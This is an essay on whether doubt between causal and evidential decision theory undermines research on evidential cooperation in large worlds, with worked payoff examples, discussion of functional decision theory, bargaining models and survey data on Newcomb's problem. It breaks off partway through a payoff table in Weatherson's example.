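# Does uncertainty about decision theory undermine research on evidential cooperation?

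## What evidential cooperation is and why its research is in doubt

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should partly serve the values of distant agents she can never affect, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are partly serving hers. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gave the idea its first long treatment, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). It matters mainly to altruists, who care about distant places as well as their own and want to know where their effort does the most good. ECL could change the answer for moral campaigning, for example. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, explains that someone who campaigns for her own moral views gains evidence that people like her elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the campaigns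 may cancel out.

Nobody can check the proposal by observation, because the agents in question are beyond the reach of any telescope. It rests on argument, and above all on a view of rational choice that many philosophers reject. On the rival view, which has more adherents, an agent has no reason to cooperate with people she cannot affect, however much they resemble her. This disagreement is why people doubt whether the subject deserves research.

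### Two theories of choice

On causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. On evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that, taken as a piece of news, gives the best expectation about the world. Both theories work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Both score an act in the same general way: take each possible outcome, multiply its value by a probability, and add up the products. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, locate the difference in which probability enters the sum:

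EDT score of act A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

CDT score of act A = Σ P(A brings about O) × V(O)

Here V(O) is the value of outcome O, and the sum runs over all outcomes. P(O | A) is the agent's credence in O assuming she performs A. P(A brings about O) is her credence that performing A would make O happen.

For most choices, the two scores rank the options the same way. Watering a plant, for example, makes it more likely to live and is also evidence that it will live. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. One person's decision can be evidence of another's in this way if the two think in much the same way.

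### A dilemma between near-copies

Take Ada and Bea, who are copies of each other except for trifles: one has forgotten a childhood holiday, the other is better at basketball. They sit in separate rooms. Each may keep 1 unit of money for herself or give the other 3, and each cares only about her own total. Neither learns what the other did until both have chosen. Ada's payoffs are these:

| | Bea gives | Bea keeps |
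|---|---|---|
| Ada gives | 3 | 0 |
| Ada keeps | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both give than if both keep, yet each does better by keeping, whatever the other does.

Suppose Ada's credence that Bea's choice will match her own is 0.9, whichever way Ada chooses. On EDT she scores the options like this:

Giving: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Keeping: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

So an evidentialist gives. If the match probability is p instead of 0.9, giving scores 3p and keeping scores 4 − 3p, so giving scores higher only when p is above 2/3.

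A causalist holds Ada's credence that Bea gives, q, fixed whether Ada gives or keeps, because Ada can't affect Bea's choice. Giving then has an expected value of 3q, and keeping has an expected value of 3q + 1. Keeping is better by 1 for any q, even if Bea were a perfect copy of Ada.

The evidentialist's answer depends on acausal influence, which is how much an agent's expectation about another agent's choice should change when she supposes one choice of her own instead of another, with no causal link between the two agents' choices. Ada's credence that Bea gives is 0.1 when Ada supposes that she herself keeps, and 0.9 when she supposes that she gives, so her acausal influence is 0.8. Supposing that she gives therefore raises the amount she expects from Bea by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. She gives up 1 by giving, so giving comes out ahead by 1.4, the difference between its expected value of 2.7 and the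 expected value of 1.3 for keeping.

High expected agreement alone does not give an evidentialist reason to give. If Ada were 90 per cent sure that Bea would give no matter what Ada did, giving would probably match Bea's choice, but Ada's influence would be zero. Giving would score 2.7 and keeping 3.7, so the evidentialist would keep too.

Oesterheld imagines exact copies who decide deterministically in identical rooms. There is no possible world in which they choose differently, so Ada is in effect picking between a world where both get 3 and a world where both get 1. The causalist replies that her choice does nothing in the other room, and that she is throwing away 1 unit whatever happens there. Causalists often add that Ada changes only her forecast of Bea, not Bea herself. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of Oesterheld's argument by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that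 studies how to reduce suffering, responds by comparing Ada's choice to flipping a light switch. In a lawful universe the light was always going to come on, so flipping the switch also "only" changes a forecast. This comparison weakens the complaint but doesn't remove it. A causalist can still say that the light would have stayed off had nobody touched the switch, whereas Bea would have chosen as she did anyway, and that the CDT formula tracks this difference.

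The dilemma also has a many-player version, which goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. As Oesterheld describes it, twenty people receive the same letter and learn from it that they think alike about odd problems of this kind. Each can cooperate, which pays every other participant $2, or defect, which pays herself $5. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for cooperating in such a case on the ground that similar reasoners will reach the same answer.

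With more players, EDT favors cooperation at a lower level of influence. If supposing that she cooperates raises the probability a player assigns to each of the other nineteen cooperating by d, she can expect $38d more from them and gives up $5. EDT therefore favors cooperation once d exceeds about 0.13, whereas Ada needed an influence of 1/3. CDT favors defection by $5 at any d.

These correlations are credences rather than recorded frequencies, so they depend on what the agent already knows. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predicting the replies, who tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen are going to defect. The player then learns almost nothing about the others from her own choice, and she no longer has the evidential reason to cooperate. He thinks situations like this are normal on Earth, where people have plenty of other evidence about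 one another, and he does not expect superrationality to guide much ordinary behaviour. The evidential reason can remain when nobody can get such evidence about the other agents.

### From near-copies to a large universe

The universe may contain many near-copies of any given person. Treutlein starts from the view that it is probably vast or infinite, with enormous numbers of civilisations in regions that have no causal contact with one another. The argument works for any universe of this kind, such as one where space goes on without end or one where quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, and the literature loosely calls all of them "multiverses". Among so many civilisations, there should be some agents who reason about decisions much as a given person on Earth does. They are called correlated agents if, when she supposes that she makes a certain choice, she considers it more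 likely that they make the same one.

The similarity has to be in features that affect the decision. In CLR's example, two agents must each decide whether to press a button, and one agent's button is red while the other's is blue. The colour hardly matters. The size of the reward might matter, but the kind of reward probably does not, so an agent who loves apples and an agent who loves money can face the same problem and solve it the same way.

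ECL needs agents who reason alike but want different things. If all the correlated agents had the same values, each would serve the others by pursuing her own, and there would be nothing to exchange. In Treutlein's model, the gains from trade vanish when an agent is certain that everyone else is of her own type. How far values vary independently of decision-making is much less certain than the size of the universe. CLR points to effective altruists, people who try to do good by evidence and calculation. Some of them share values but disagree about decision theory, while others agree about decision theory but have different values. That is a thin sample from which to infer anything about other civilisations, and CLR concedes in the same text that the assumption that values and decision-making can vary separately is far from trivial.

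The agents must also care about what happens far away, because otherwise they cannot gain from anything done there. Someone who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, gains when a distant civilisation reduces it.

Cooperation also requires that the agents have something worth exchanging. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can keep working on what remains, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or create a flourishing society with art, science and happy lives, for a gain of 100 by the values of others. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting events also faces diminishing returns. Her world is fascinating but full of misery, much of which she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. Each agent would be far better off by her own values if both helped than if neither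 did.

Treutlein quantifies such a case using two types of agent that start with equal resources and get diminishing returns from spending on any one goal. The gains from trade are largest when each type thinks the other is as common as itself. They shrink as that belief weakens, roughly with its square if returns follow a square root, and more slowly if returns are logarithmic. The expected gains therefore depend heavily on which other agents exist and how common they are, which we can only guess.

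These agents cannot communicate, and nobody can verify or enforce a bargain between them. Each is in Ada's position, but with a huge number of counterparts instead of one. They all do better if everyone helps than if nobody does, but each would most like to be the only one who refuses. Under EDT, the correlation between their decisions gives each agent a reason to help without an enforceable bargain, because her choice to help or free-ride is evidence that more of the agents who reason as she does will choose the same. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her. She serves the values she can serve most effectively and expects agents well placed to serve hers to do the same.

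In acausal trade, a related idea, each party predicts or simulates the other's reasoning and helps only if the other would help in return. ECL doesn't require a model of a particular partner, because the agent can use its own decision to predict what everyone who reasons in relevantly the same way will decide.

Oesterheld's recommendations for acting on evidential cooperation are fairly modest given the unusual reasoning behind them. He favours promoting ordinary cooperation between people with different values, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also favours making sure that humanity's more capable descendants practise superrational cooperation, since they would be better at working out what distant agents want.

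### The objection in three strengths

A causalist can accept the vast universe, the similar reasoners with other values, and even the size of the possible gains, and still deny that any of this gives her a reason to help, because her helping does not cause any of the gains. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper on choosing while unsure of one's own place in the world, made this point before ECL had a name. According to the paper, causal decision theorists will not cooperate with separate agents they do not interact with, and it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with them, because they would not return the favour. Two evidentialists could cooperate if they thought they were likely to reach the same decision.

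The broadest form of the objection is that research on ECL is worthless if CDT is true. Supporters of ECL largely accept the premise that ECL depends on an acausal decision theory, which lets correlations between choices count without a causal link. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) defines ECL as what one ought to do if one endorses such a theory.

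A causalist mostly cannot get the benefits of evidential cooperation by committing in advance to cooperate. If she learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, she has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating, because her choice today can affect every copy made from her. But agents in remote regions do not descend from her future self, so her commitment cannot affect them. Oesterheld allows an exception for a weaker form of cooperation if quantum mechanics describes branching worlds, since future branches do descend from the present one.

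So if CDT is true, the main recommendation of ECL fails. That alone doesn't make the research worthless, because people decide what to study before they know which theory is true. Only someone who is nearly certain of CDT can easily conclude that the research is worthless. CDT and EDT are also not the only candidates. The philosopher Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that some well-known cases support CDT and others support EDT, and that a new account is needed to get all of them right. Another alternative is functional decision theory, on which one chooses as if setting the output of a procedure that one's copies also run.

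A more moderate objector says that the research is premature until philosophers have settled decision theory. The closest thing to a published statement of this objection is a reader's comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, a list of questions and answers by proponents of ECL. The commenter thinks decision theory has so many open problems, and is progressing so slowly, that people are unlikely to solve it in time to give an AI system a finished theory and let it decide whether to engage in ECL. The commenter thinks it would be better to make AI philosophically competent and have it solve decision theory first. Chi Nguyen, one of the proponents, replied that she agreed with a lot of this, and that she had not committed fully to the subject partly because she lacked exciting ideas for what to do.

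The comment supports delaying a consequential decision, which is compatible with welcoming research in the meantime. Calling the research premature also requires showing that work done before the theory is settled will be of little use, and the comment does not argue for that. Nguyen has supported research more firmly elsewhere. Her appeal with Oesterheld and Emery Cooper on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, is titled *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*. It describes work on how AI systems reason about such choices as urgent and impossible to leave to a later, AI-assisted generation. One of the project's funders, Thomas Larsen, gave money even though he thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress at all and was unsure whether progress would do good. His worry was about the difficulty of the subject, so a proof that CDT is false would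 not remove it.

On the mildest version of this doubt, the research can continue but nobody should act on it. Several writers hold something like this view, though mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with CDT. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* fully accepts that people should in theory engage in ECL, but denies that they should behave any differently in practice. To have reason to do so, they would need counterparts with different values, and would need to know what those values are, how common each is and which actions would serve them. The post considers the premises of the arguments on these points very questionable. DiGiovanni is sceptical on similar grounds. He thinks it plausible that agents are much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. Even CLR's sympathetic 2017 summary left open whether the idea has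 any implications for action, and CLR's *Overview* of the literature notes that ECL is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

The version that does rest on decision theory is again closest to the comment about AI, with its advice to settle the theory before deciding whether to cooperate. MacAskill and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that an altruist who is unsure between EDT and CDT should usually follow EDT, because correlated agents raise the stakes only if EDT is true. This dispute matters more for some acts than for others. There are plenty of ordinary reasons to promote moral reflection, so someone who doubts EDT loses little by doing it. Building an AI system to spend a large share of its resources on the guessed values of distant strangers is riskier, because if CDT is true, spending those resources brings nothing in return.

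## Which decision theories support evidential cooperation

Someone who doubts EDT might still accept ECL on other grounds. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) list EDT, functional decision theory (FDT), updatelessness and superrationality as grounds for ECL. They claim that all four arguably give a reason to cooperate with a near-copy, and that this reason extends to similar cases. If they are right, only CDT would count against ECL.

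The claim can hold for some opponents and fail for others. Ada might play the dilemma against an exact copy of herself, against her near-copy Bea, or against a stranger in a remote region of the universe who has different goals, options and knowledge. Most of the published arguments are about copies, but ECL involves cooperating with the stranger.

On standard CDT, Ada keeps her money in all three cases. On EDT, she gives to the exact copy, and she gives to Bea if her acausal influence on Bea is above 1/3.

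EDT's answer about the stranger depends on Ada's credences. An evidentialist applies the same rule to the stranger as to Bea, but with different numbers. Ada's influence on any one stranger is presumably tiny, but there may be a great many strangers. In Hofstadter's game, the average influence a player needs falls as others join, from about 0.13 with nineteen others to 2.5 in a billion with a billion others. People dispute whether anyone's influence on strangers with other values is even that large.

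### Functional decision theory and near-copies

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes FDT. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The theory relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. For example, suppose two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but if both work properly they must agree, because they compute the same thing. To evaluate a different output, an FDT agent supposes that her function has that output, changes everything that depends on it, and holds the rest of the world fixed.

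FDT therefore counts fewer correlations than EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, but the lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision, so under FDT she smokes. For ECL, the question is whether the link between Ada and a distant stranger is more like the link between the calculators or the one between smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares give some support to the calculator comparison when they imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory.

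FDT clearly leads to cooperation with an exact copy. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, the agent and its copy share a single course of reasoning, so an FDT agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

Near-copies are a harder case. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of an agent still depends on her decision, but more weakly. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) quantifies this. If two agents' decisions are 80 per cent correlated, an FDT agent who supposes that her function outputs "cooperate" gives the other agent a 0.8 chance of cooperating. With Ada's payoffs, giving would then score 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and keeping would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The FDT agent stops cooperating against a CDT agent, who doesn't share her function.

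Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, disputes that the reasoning about copies extends to near-copies. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and no two of them will do it in the same way. Strictly speaking, each then computes a different function. Both calculations derive from the ideal theory, but neither derives from the other, so when Ada supposes that her own calculation has a different output, Bea's output stays the same.

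Suppose Ada and Bea each try to work out what the ideal theory recommends, and each gets it right with probability 0.95, with independent errors. Ada initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend giving or keeping. If she treats her own choice as evidence about Bea's, her credence that they match is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Giving then has an expected payoff of 2.715 and keeping 1.285, so she gives. If she instead supposes that only her own calculation changes, Bea's chance of giving stays at 0.5. Giving then has an expected payoff of 1.5 and keeping 2.5, so she keeps.

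Kollin therefore recommends a version of the theory that uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does, instead of these logical counterfactuals. An agent who follows the counterfactual version is like a causal decision theorist who regards a perfect copy as literally herself. She would cooperate with the copy, but not if their rooms differed slightly in colour.

Kollin replies to three objections to this. The first is that Ada and Bea might happen to use exactly the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to matter, because there are so many possible approximations and even a small difference spoils the match. The second is that the prisoner's dilemma might be simple enough for both to apply the ideal theory without error. Kollin answers that they would still have to draw exactly the same line between the problems they solve exactly and those they approximate. The third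 is that Ada might reason as if she were setting the output of the ideal theory, from which both calculations derive. Kollin argues that two agents who reason this way end up defecting, because each expects this reasoning to make the other cooperate and exploits that.

A reader of Kollin's post objects that this takes the rules about logical functions too seriously. People add such functions to a model of the world because they are useful, the reader argues, and different agents may define them differently. Ada could then represent her reasoning and Bea's as two noisy readings of one function, and supposing a different output would affect both. The reply seems fair, but it leaves FDT without a definite verdict, since Ada cooperates if she defines the function broadly enough to cover Bea's reasoning and defects if she defines it more narrowly. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory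 account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions, and they regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

Nguyen and Aldred also acknowledge the gap. Their best guess is that supporters of FDT at least want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies, and they add that Kollin's argument might force those supporters to propose a new theory. Kollin's conclusion is also conditional, because he assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent. His argument therefore can't persuade a causalist that cooperation is right.

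### What updatelessness and superrationality add

The stranger poses a further problem for FDT because his situation differs from Ada's. Even if they use the same function, they feed different inputs into it, and the output for one input does not necessarily determine the output for another. Kollin suggests that updatelessness might help. An updateless agent follows the policy she would have endorsed before she learned her situation. Before Ada knows which side of the game she is on, she can consider the policy "cooperate if I am player 1, and cooperate if I am player 2". Both players face the same choice of policy at that point, even though they will later choose between different acts.

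Oesterheld illustrates updatelessness with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a perfect predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, when paying only costs it $100.

The same updateless attitude preserves cooperation when players learn things that would otherwise undermine it. In Oesterheld's story about the postal worker, a player who follows the policy she would have chosen before hearing his prediction still cooperates, and others who reason like her and got similarly discouraging news may do so too. Nguyen and Aldred see a similar problem on a larger scale. Distant superintelligences may already know what people on Earth do, in which case the superintelligences' choices could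 not influence anything about Earth. Anyone who wants to cooperate with them may have to be updateless or decide when to stop learning about other civilisations.

Updatelessness has drawbacks too. If two agents differ in computing power, making the game symmetrical might require the stronger one to leave some of that power unused and act on a worse estimate. Updatelessness also requires an agent to believe that it could have been on the other side. It can't replace a theory that takes correlations into account, because the version of FDT that defects against near-copies in Kollin's argument is already updateless.

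In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) shows how agents can be identical and still want different things. Two nationalists may both hold "my country right or wrong" and support opposite sides, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. Armstrong's principles for identical agents don't cover agents who differ, so he adds "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to another's that come true if the agents hold them. Agents can put such linkings into practice by openly promising to act on them. But nobody on Earth can hear a promise made in a remote region, so Ada would have to assume that the stranger believes in the same linking.

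Superrationality seems to support cooperation with a stranger more directly, because Hofstadter's players only have to be rational and know this about each other. They needn't be copies or share any values. Hofstadter compares them to schoolchildren, who all get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13.

The premise that all rational players will choose alike doesn't by itself favour cooperation, since a causalist can accept it and predict that they will all defect. To get cooperation, a player must also treat her own choice as settling what everyone else will do, or at least as evidence about it, which CDT denies. Superrationality is better understood as an argument for strong correlation between players' choices than as a separate theory of choice.

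Hofstadter's trial gives little reason to assume that clever people will agree. He tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues, and fourteen defected. Some of the six who cooperated had other motives, such as not wanting to appear in an international journal as a defector. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the similarity of decision procedures, because outside thought experiments no game master tells the players that everyone is rational.

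### Causal theories that cooperate

Some theories that count as causal recommend cooperation with copies. Treutlein names variants by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Roland Poellinger, on which an agent should consider what her choice indicates about another agent with identical source code. Oesterheld adds that Spohn's variant still gives the usual causalist answer in medical cases like the one about smoking. A proof that "CDT is true" would therefore rule out all cooperation with copies only if it also ruled out these variants. But an agent with identical source code is the easiest case, and extending the result to near-copies and strangers would take further argument.

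| | Exact copy | Near-copy | Distant stranger with other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CDT | Keep | Keep | Don't help |
| Spohn's and Poellinger's variants of CDT | Give | Needs further argument | Needs further argument |
| EDT | Give | Give if influence is above 1/3 | Help if total influence is large enough |
| FDT with logical counterfactuals | Give | Disputed | Disputed, and harder because the situations differ |
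| Updateless EDT | Give | Give if the correlation is strong enough | Can help even after learning what others do |
| Superrationality | Give | Give if both are superrational | Help if the stranger is superrational |

The convergence that Nguyen and Aldred describe holds for exact copies. But that case matters least for ECL because, as they point out, exact copies share one's values and so offer no gains from trade. For the stranger, nearly all the support for cooperating comes from treating one's own choice as evidence. Updatelessness and superrationality can strengthen that reasoning but not replace it. So someone who is 50 per cent confident that some noncausal theory is true should be less than 50 per cent confident that the true theory supports ECL.

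Kollin borrows a classification of decision theories from Scott Garrabrant. A theory can use conditional probabilities or counterfactuals, it can update on what the agent has learned or not, and it can treat the agent as a physical thing or as an algorithm. These three choices are independent, so there are eight possible theories. Support for ECL depends most on the choice between conditional probabilities and counterfactuals, and two people who both reject standard CDT can disagree about that choice.

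### Cooperation across quantum branches

Oesterheld's exception for standard causalists depends on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches, creating near-copies of each person.

Suppose Ada expects some of her successors in future branches to care mainly about art and others mainly about suffering. If each successor serves only her own values, they miss gains from trade. Ada can commit now to a policy of all of them helping one another. Her commitment causes each successor to cooperate, so CDT supports it as long as she cares about how things go in those branches. Once the branches have split, a successor without the commitment would have no causal reason to help those in other branches.

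The argument is limited because when a CDT agent rewrites her own decision theory, the new theory still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite. If a predictor scanned Ada yesterday, a commitment she makes today can't affect the prediction, so her new theory will treat the prediction as fixed. A commenter discusses this limit in response to *Can you control the past*, an essay about choices that correlate with distant events.

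The causalist can therefore justify cooperation only among Ada's successors. Most of them will presumably share many of Ada's values, at least at first, so they have less to gain from trade than strangers would. The argument also requires that Ada can bind her successors and that the Everett interpretation is correct.

### A bargain without contact

Even an agent who has a reason to help distant strangers needs to know how much to help and whom. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem. His model has n players in separate universes, and each has a type, which stands for her values and her circumstances. A player knows her own type and has beliefs about how common the other types are. Every player of a given type follows the same strategy. For a player of type t, the expected value of a set of strategies is:

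EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is the value that a player of type t′ produces for type t, P(t′ | t) is a type-t player's credence that any given other player has type t′, and the sum covers all types. The formula assumes that value adds up across universes, which suits someone who cares about total welfare but not someone who cares about average welfare. When n is very large, the value a player produces for herself in her own universe makes up very little of the total.

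A compromise then benefits type t if the expected gains from the other types outweigh the expected loss from her own type's concessions. The loss is weighted by P(t | t), because everyone of her type makes the same concessions.

Suppose there are two types, and each player divides one unit of resources between the two types' goals, with square-root returns. If each type thinks that half of the other players have the opposite values, the best symmetrical compromise is an even split, and both types gain about 41 per cent over what they would get if everyone served only their own goals. If each type thinks that a quarter of the others have the opposite values, the best compromise is for each player to give 10 per cent of its resources to the other type's goals, and the gain falls to about 5 per cent. If the proportion is a tenth, the gain is about 0.6 per cent. ECL could therefore make very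 little difference even if a noncausal theory is true.

When the types differ in what they can offer, the players need a rule for choosing among compromises. Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the feasible outcome with the largest product of the players' gains, measured against the outcome without a compromise. For example, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 9 and 1 because 16 is more than 9, although the total gain is smaller. Treutlein thinks agents who can't talk to one another could naturally converge on this solution, because it is the only one that satisfies a few plausible principles.

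An efficient compromise requires all the cooperators to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If one civilisation gave up a lot of art to prevent a little suffering while another did the reverse, both sets of values could gain if the first made more art and the second prevented more suffering. Oesterheld suggested choosing the weights by putting all the utility functions on a common scale. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise, which would give them no reason to take part.

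The Nash solution has difficulties too. No actual bargaining takes place, so it isn't clear what counts as disagreement. It could be the outcome in which everyone pursues her own values, or the one in which players choose threats to improve their bargaining position. Treutlein shows that starting from threats can make some players worse off than if everyone had ignored the others. A subgroup may also do better by leaving the full compromise and cooperating among themselves. In some cases, two players who cooperate harm a third, and no stable compromise improves on everyone pursuing her own values.

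Almost none of this assumes a noncausal theory. A causal decision theorist can calculate the gains, compare the compromises and check whether a subgroup would leave. She disagrees with Treutlein's account of why a player would carry out her side of the compromise, which uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts, under which each act that a player might actually choose is best for her conditional on her choosing it.

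In Ada and Bea's dilemma, both giving can be a dependency equilibrium. Suppose both will almost certainly give, but if either keeps, the other does too. Ada then expects about 3 conditional on giving and 1 conditional on keeping. (The definition takes the limit as the probability of keeping goes to zero, so that the expected payoff conditional on keeping stays defined.) A causalist would object that Ada should hold Bea's act fixed when comparing her options.

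Treutlein proves that if the players' acts are independent of one another, a dependency equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium, in which each player does best given what the others do. In his model, everyone then pursues her own values at home. So only the correlation between the players' acts gives an individual a reason to carry out a good compromise.

He also proves that any outcome that improves on the ordinary equilibrium for every player is a dependency equilibrium. These outcomes include the Nash bargaining solution, but also many others. Mutual keeping is also a dependency equilibrium in Ada's dilemma, if a player who gives should expect the other to keep. So the proof shows that evidentialists could consistently cooperate, but not that they have good evidence for the beliefs that would make cooperation best.

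### Which research questions depend on a noncausal theory

Even if CDT is true, work on bargaining solutions keeps most of its value. Groups on Earth with different values also have to choose among compromises, decide what happens if they fail to agree, and worry about subgroups leaving. They can sign contracts, which give them a reason to comply even if their choices aren't correlated.

The likely values of other civilisations are also worth studying on CDT. Oesterheld looks for clues in biological and cultural evolution, and a causal decision theorist can also ask what evolved minds tend to care about, though she would have less practical use for the answer unless she expected to meet another civilisation. The same goes for the size of the universe. Oesterheld discusses infinite space, endless cycles of expansion and collapse, and an inflating cosmos that keeps producing new regions. These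 are questions for physics and don't depend on a theory of rational choice.

Research on how people and other agents actually choose would also survive. Oesterheld cites experiments in which people defected in a prisoner's dilemma 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. This pattern fits the idea that people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's when they don't know it, although the standard explanation is that they are being irrational. A causalist can accept either explanation. She can also study Oesterheld's suggestion that evolution would favour cooperation with near-copies on a planet where agents reproduce in proportion to their winnings, because it is about which agents spread, not which choices are rational.

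If CDT is true, other questions no longer matter in practice. Nobody needs to know how strongly their choice correlates with a stranger's to decide whether to help, or to avoid learning about other civilisations for fear of losing influence over them. ECL would also give no reason to change one's priorities. Nguyen and Aldred report Lukas Finnveden's estimate that ECL makes the case for work on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. On standard CDT that factor is 1, apart from whatever the argument about quantum branches can add.

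Under causal decision theory, the question of whom to help would also disappear. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice has acausal influence on Bob, Bob has it on Charlie, and Charlie has it on Alice. They think Alice should benefit Charlie, because if she follows a policy of helping whoever influences her, this is evidence that Bob follows it too and therefore helps her. For a causalist, none of the three influences the others, so Alice has no such reason to help Bob or Charlie.

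## How confident one can be in causal decision theory

Questions about acausal influence matter in practice only to people who give some credence to a noncausal theory. They may not need to give it much, if MacAskill and colleagues are right that an altruist should act on EDT even when she has significantly higher credence in CDT. Whether someone is 60 or 80 per cent confident in CDT might then make little difference to their view of ECL, but being almost certain of CDT could settle the matter. The evidence on whether anyone can reasonably be that certain comes from philosophers' opinions and from invented cases in which following CDT or EDT seems to be a mistake.

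### What philosophers think about Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Under CDT, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being there. The problem resembles Ada's dilemma with Bea, with the predictor in Bea's place.

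The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked their colleagues about Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent favoured one box, and 31 per cent gave some other answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it.

Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one. The post's author favours one-boxing and considers the specialists "astonishingly wrong". Of the other fields in the post, only aesthetics (14 respondents) and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17 respondents) leaned towards one box.

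The specialists have presumably thought hardest about the arguments, so their answers are some reason to lean towards two-boxing. But a survey can't show whether the arguments persuaded them or they picked up the view from their teachers. The sample of 48 is also small. Even if it were random, the true share of two-boxers among decision theorists could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

The fact that 73 per cent of experts favour two-boxing also doesn't mean that two-boxing has a 73 per cent probability of being right. Suppose the 35 two-boxers among the 48 are each 80 per cent confident in two-boxing, the 10 one-boxers are each 20 per cent confident in it, and the remaining 3 are at 50 per cent. Their average credence in two-boxing is then about 66 per cent. If the two-boxers and one-boxers were all certain, the average would still be only 76 per cent. Someone who defers to the specialists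 would therefore favour two-boxing moderately, and would need further grounds to be nearly certain of it.

The survey question was also about which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, not which decision theory to accept. Someone can take one box without accepting EDT, since functional decision theory recommends it too, and two-boxers accept many different causal theories.

### The complaint that two-boxers end up poorer

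The best-known objection to CDT is that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with about $1,000, while one-boxers leave with about $1,000,000. Everyone, including the causalist, can predict this. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price conclude that one-boxing is the rational choice.

Causalists reply that the predictor offered the one-boxers a better deal. A two-boxer faces an empty opaque box and takes the most money available. Wolfgang Schwarz compares this to a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because comparing how people fare is only relevant if they face the same choice.

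The comparison is not quite fair to the evidentialist, because the host at Schwarz's dinner rewards people for the theory they have endorsed. Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent is going to do, so a committed causalist who took one box would probably find the million too. The causalist can grant this and still reply that leaving the $1,000 behind gains her nothing once the predictor has filled the boxes. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a causal theory around this thought. It holds that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates in the long run, not the wealth she ends up with.

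Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, attacks the complaint in another way, with a game in which the evidentialist ends up poorer. The chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A predictor hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. He has not seen the coin, but he has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the chooser would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. He wants to guess correctly. The chooser's payoffs are these:

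| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
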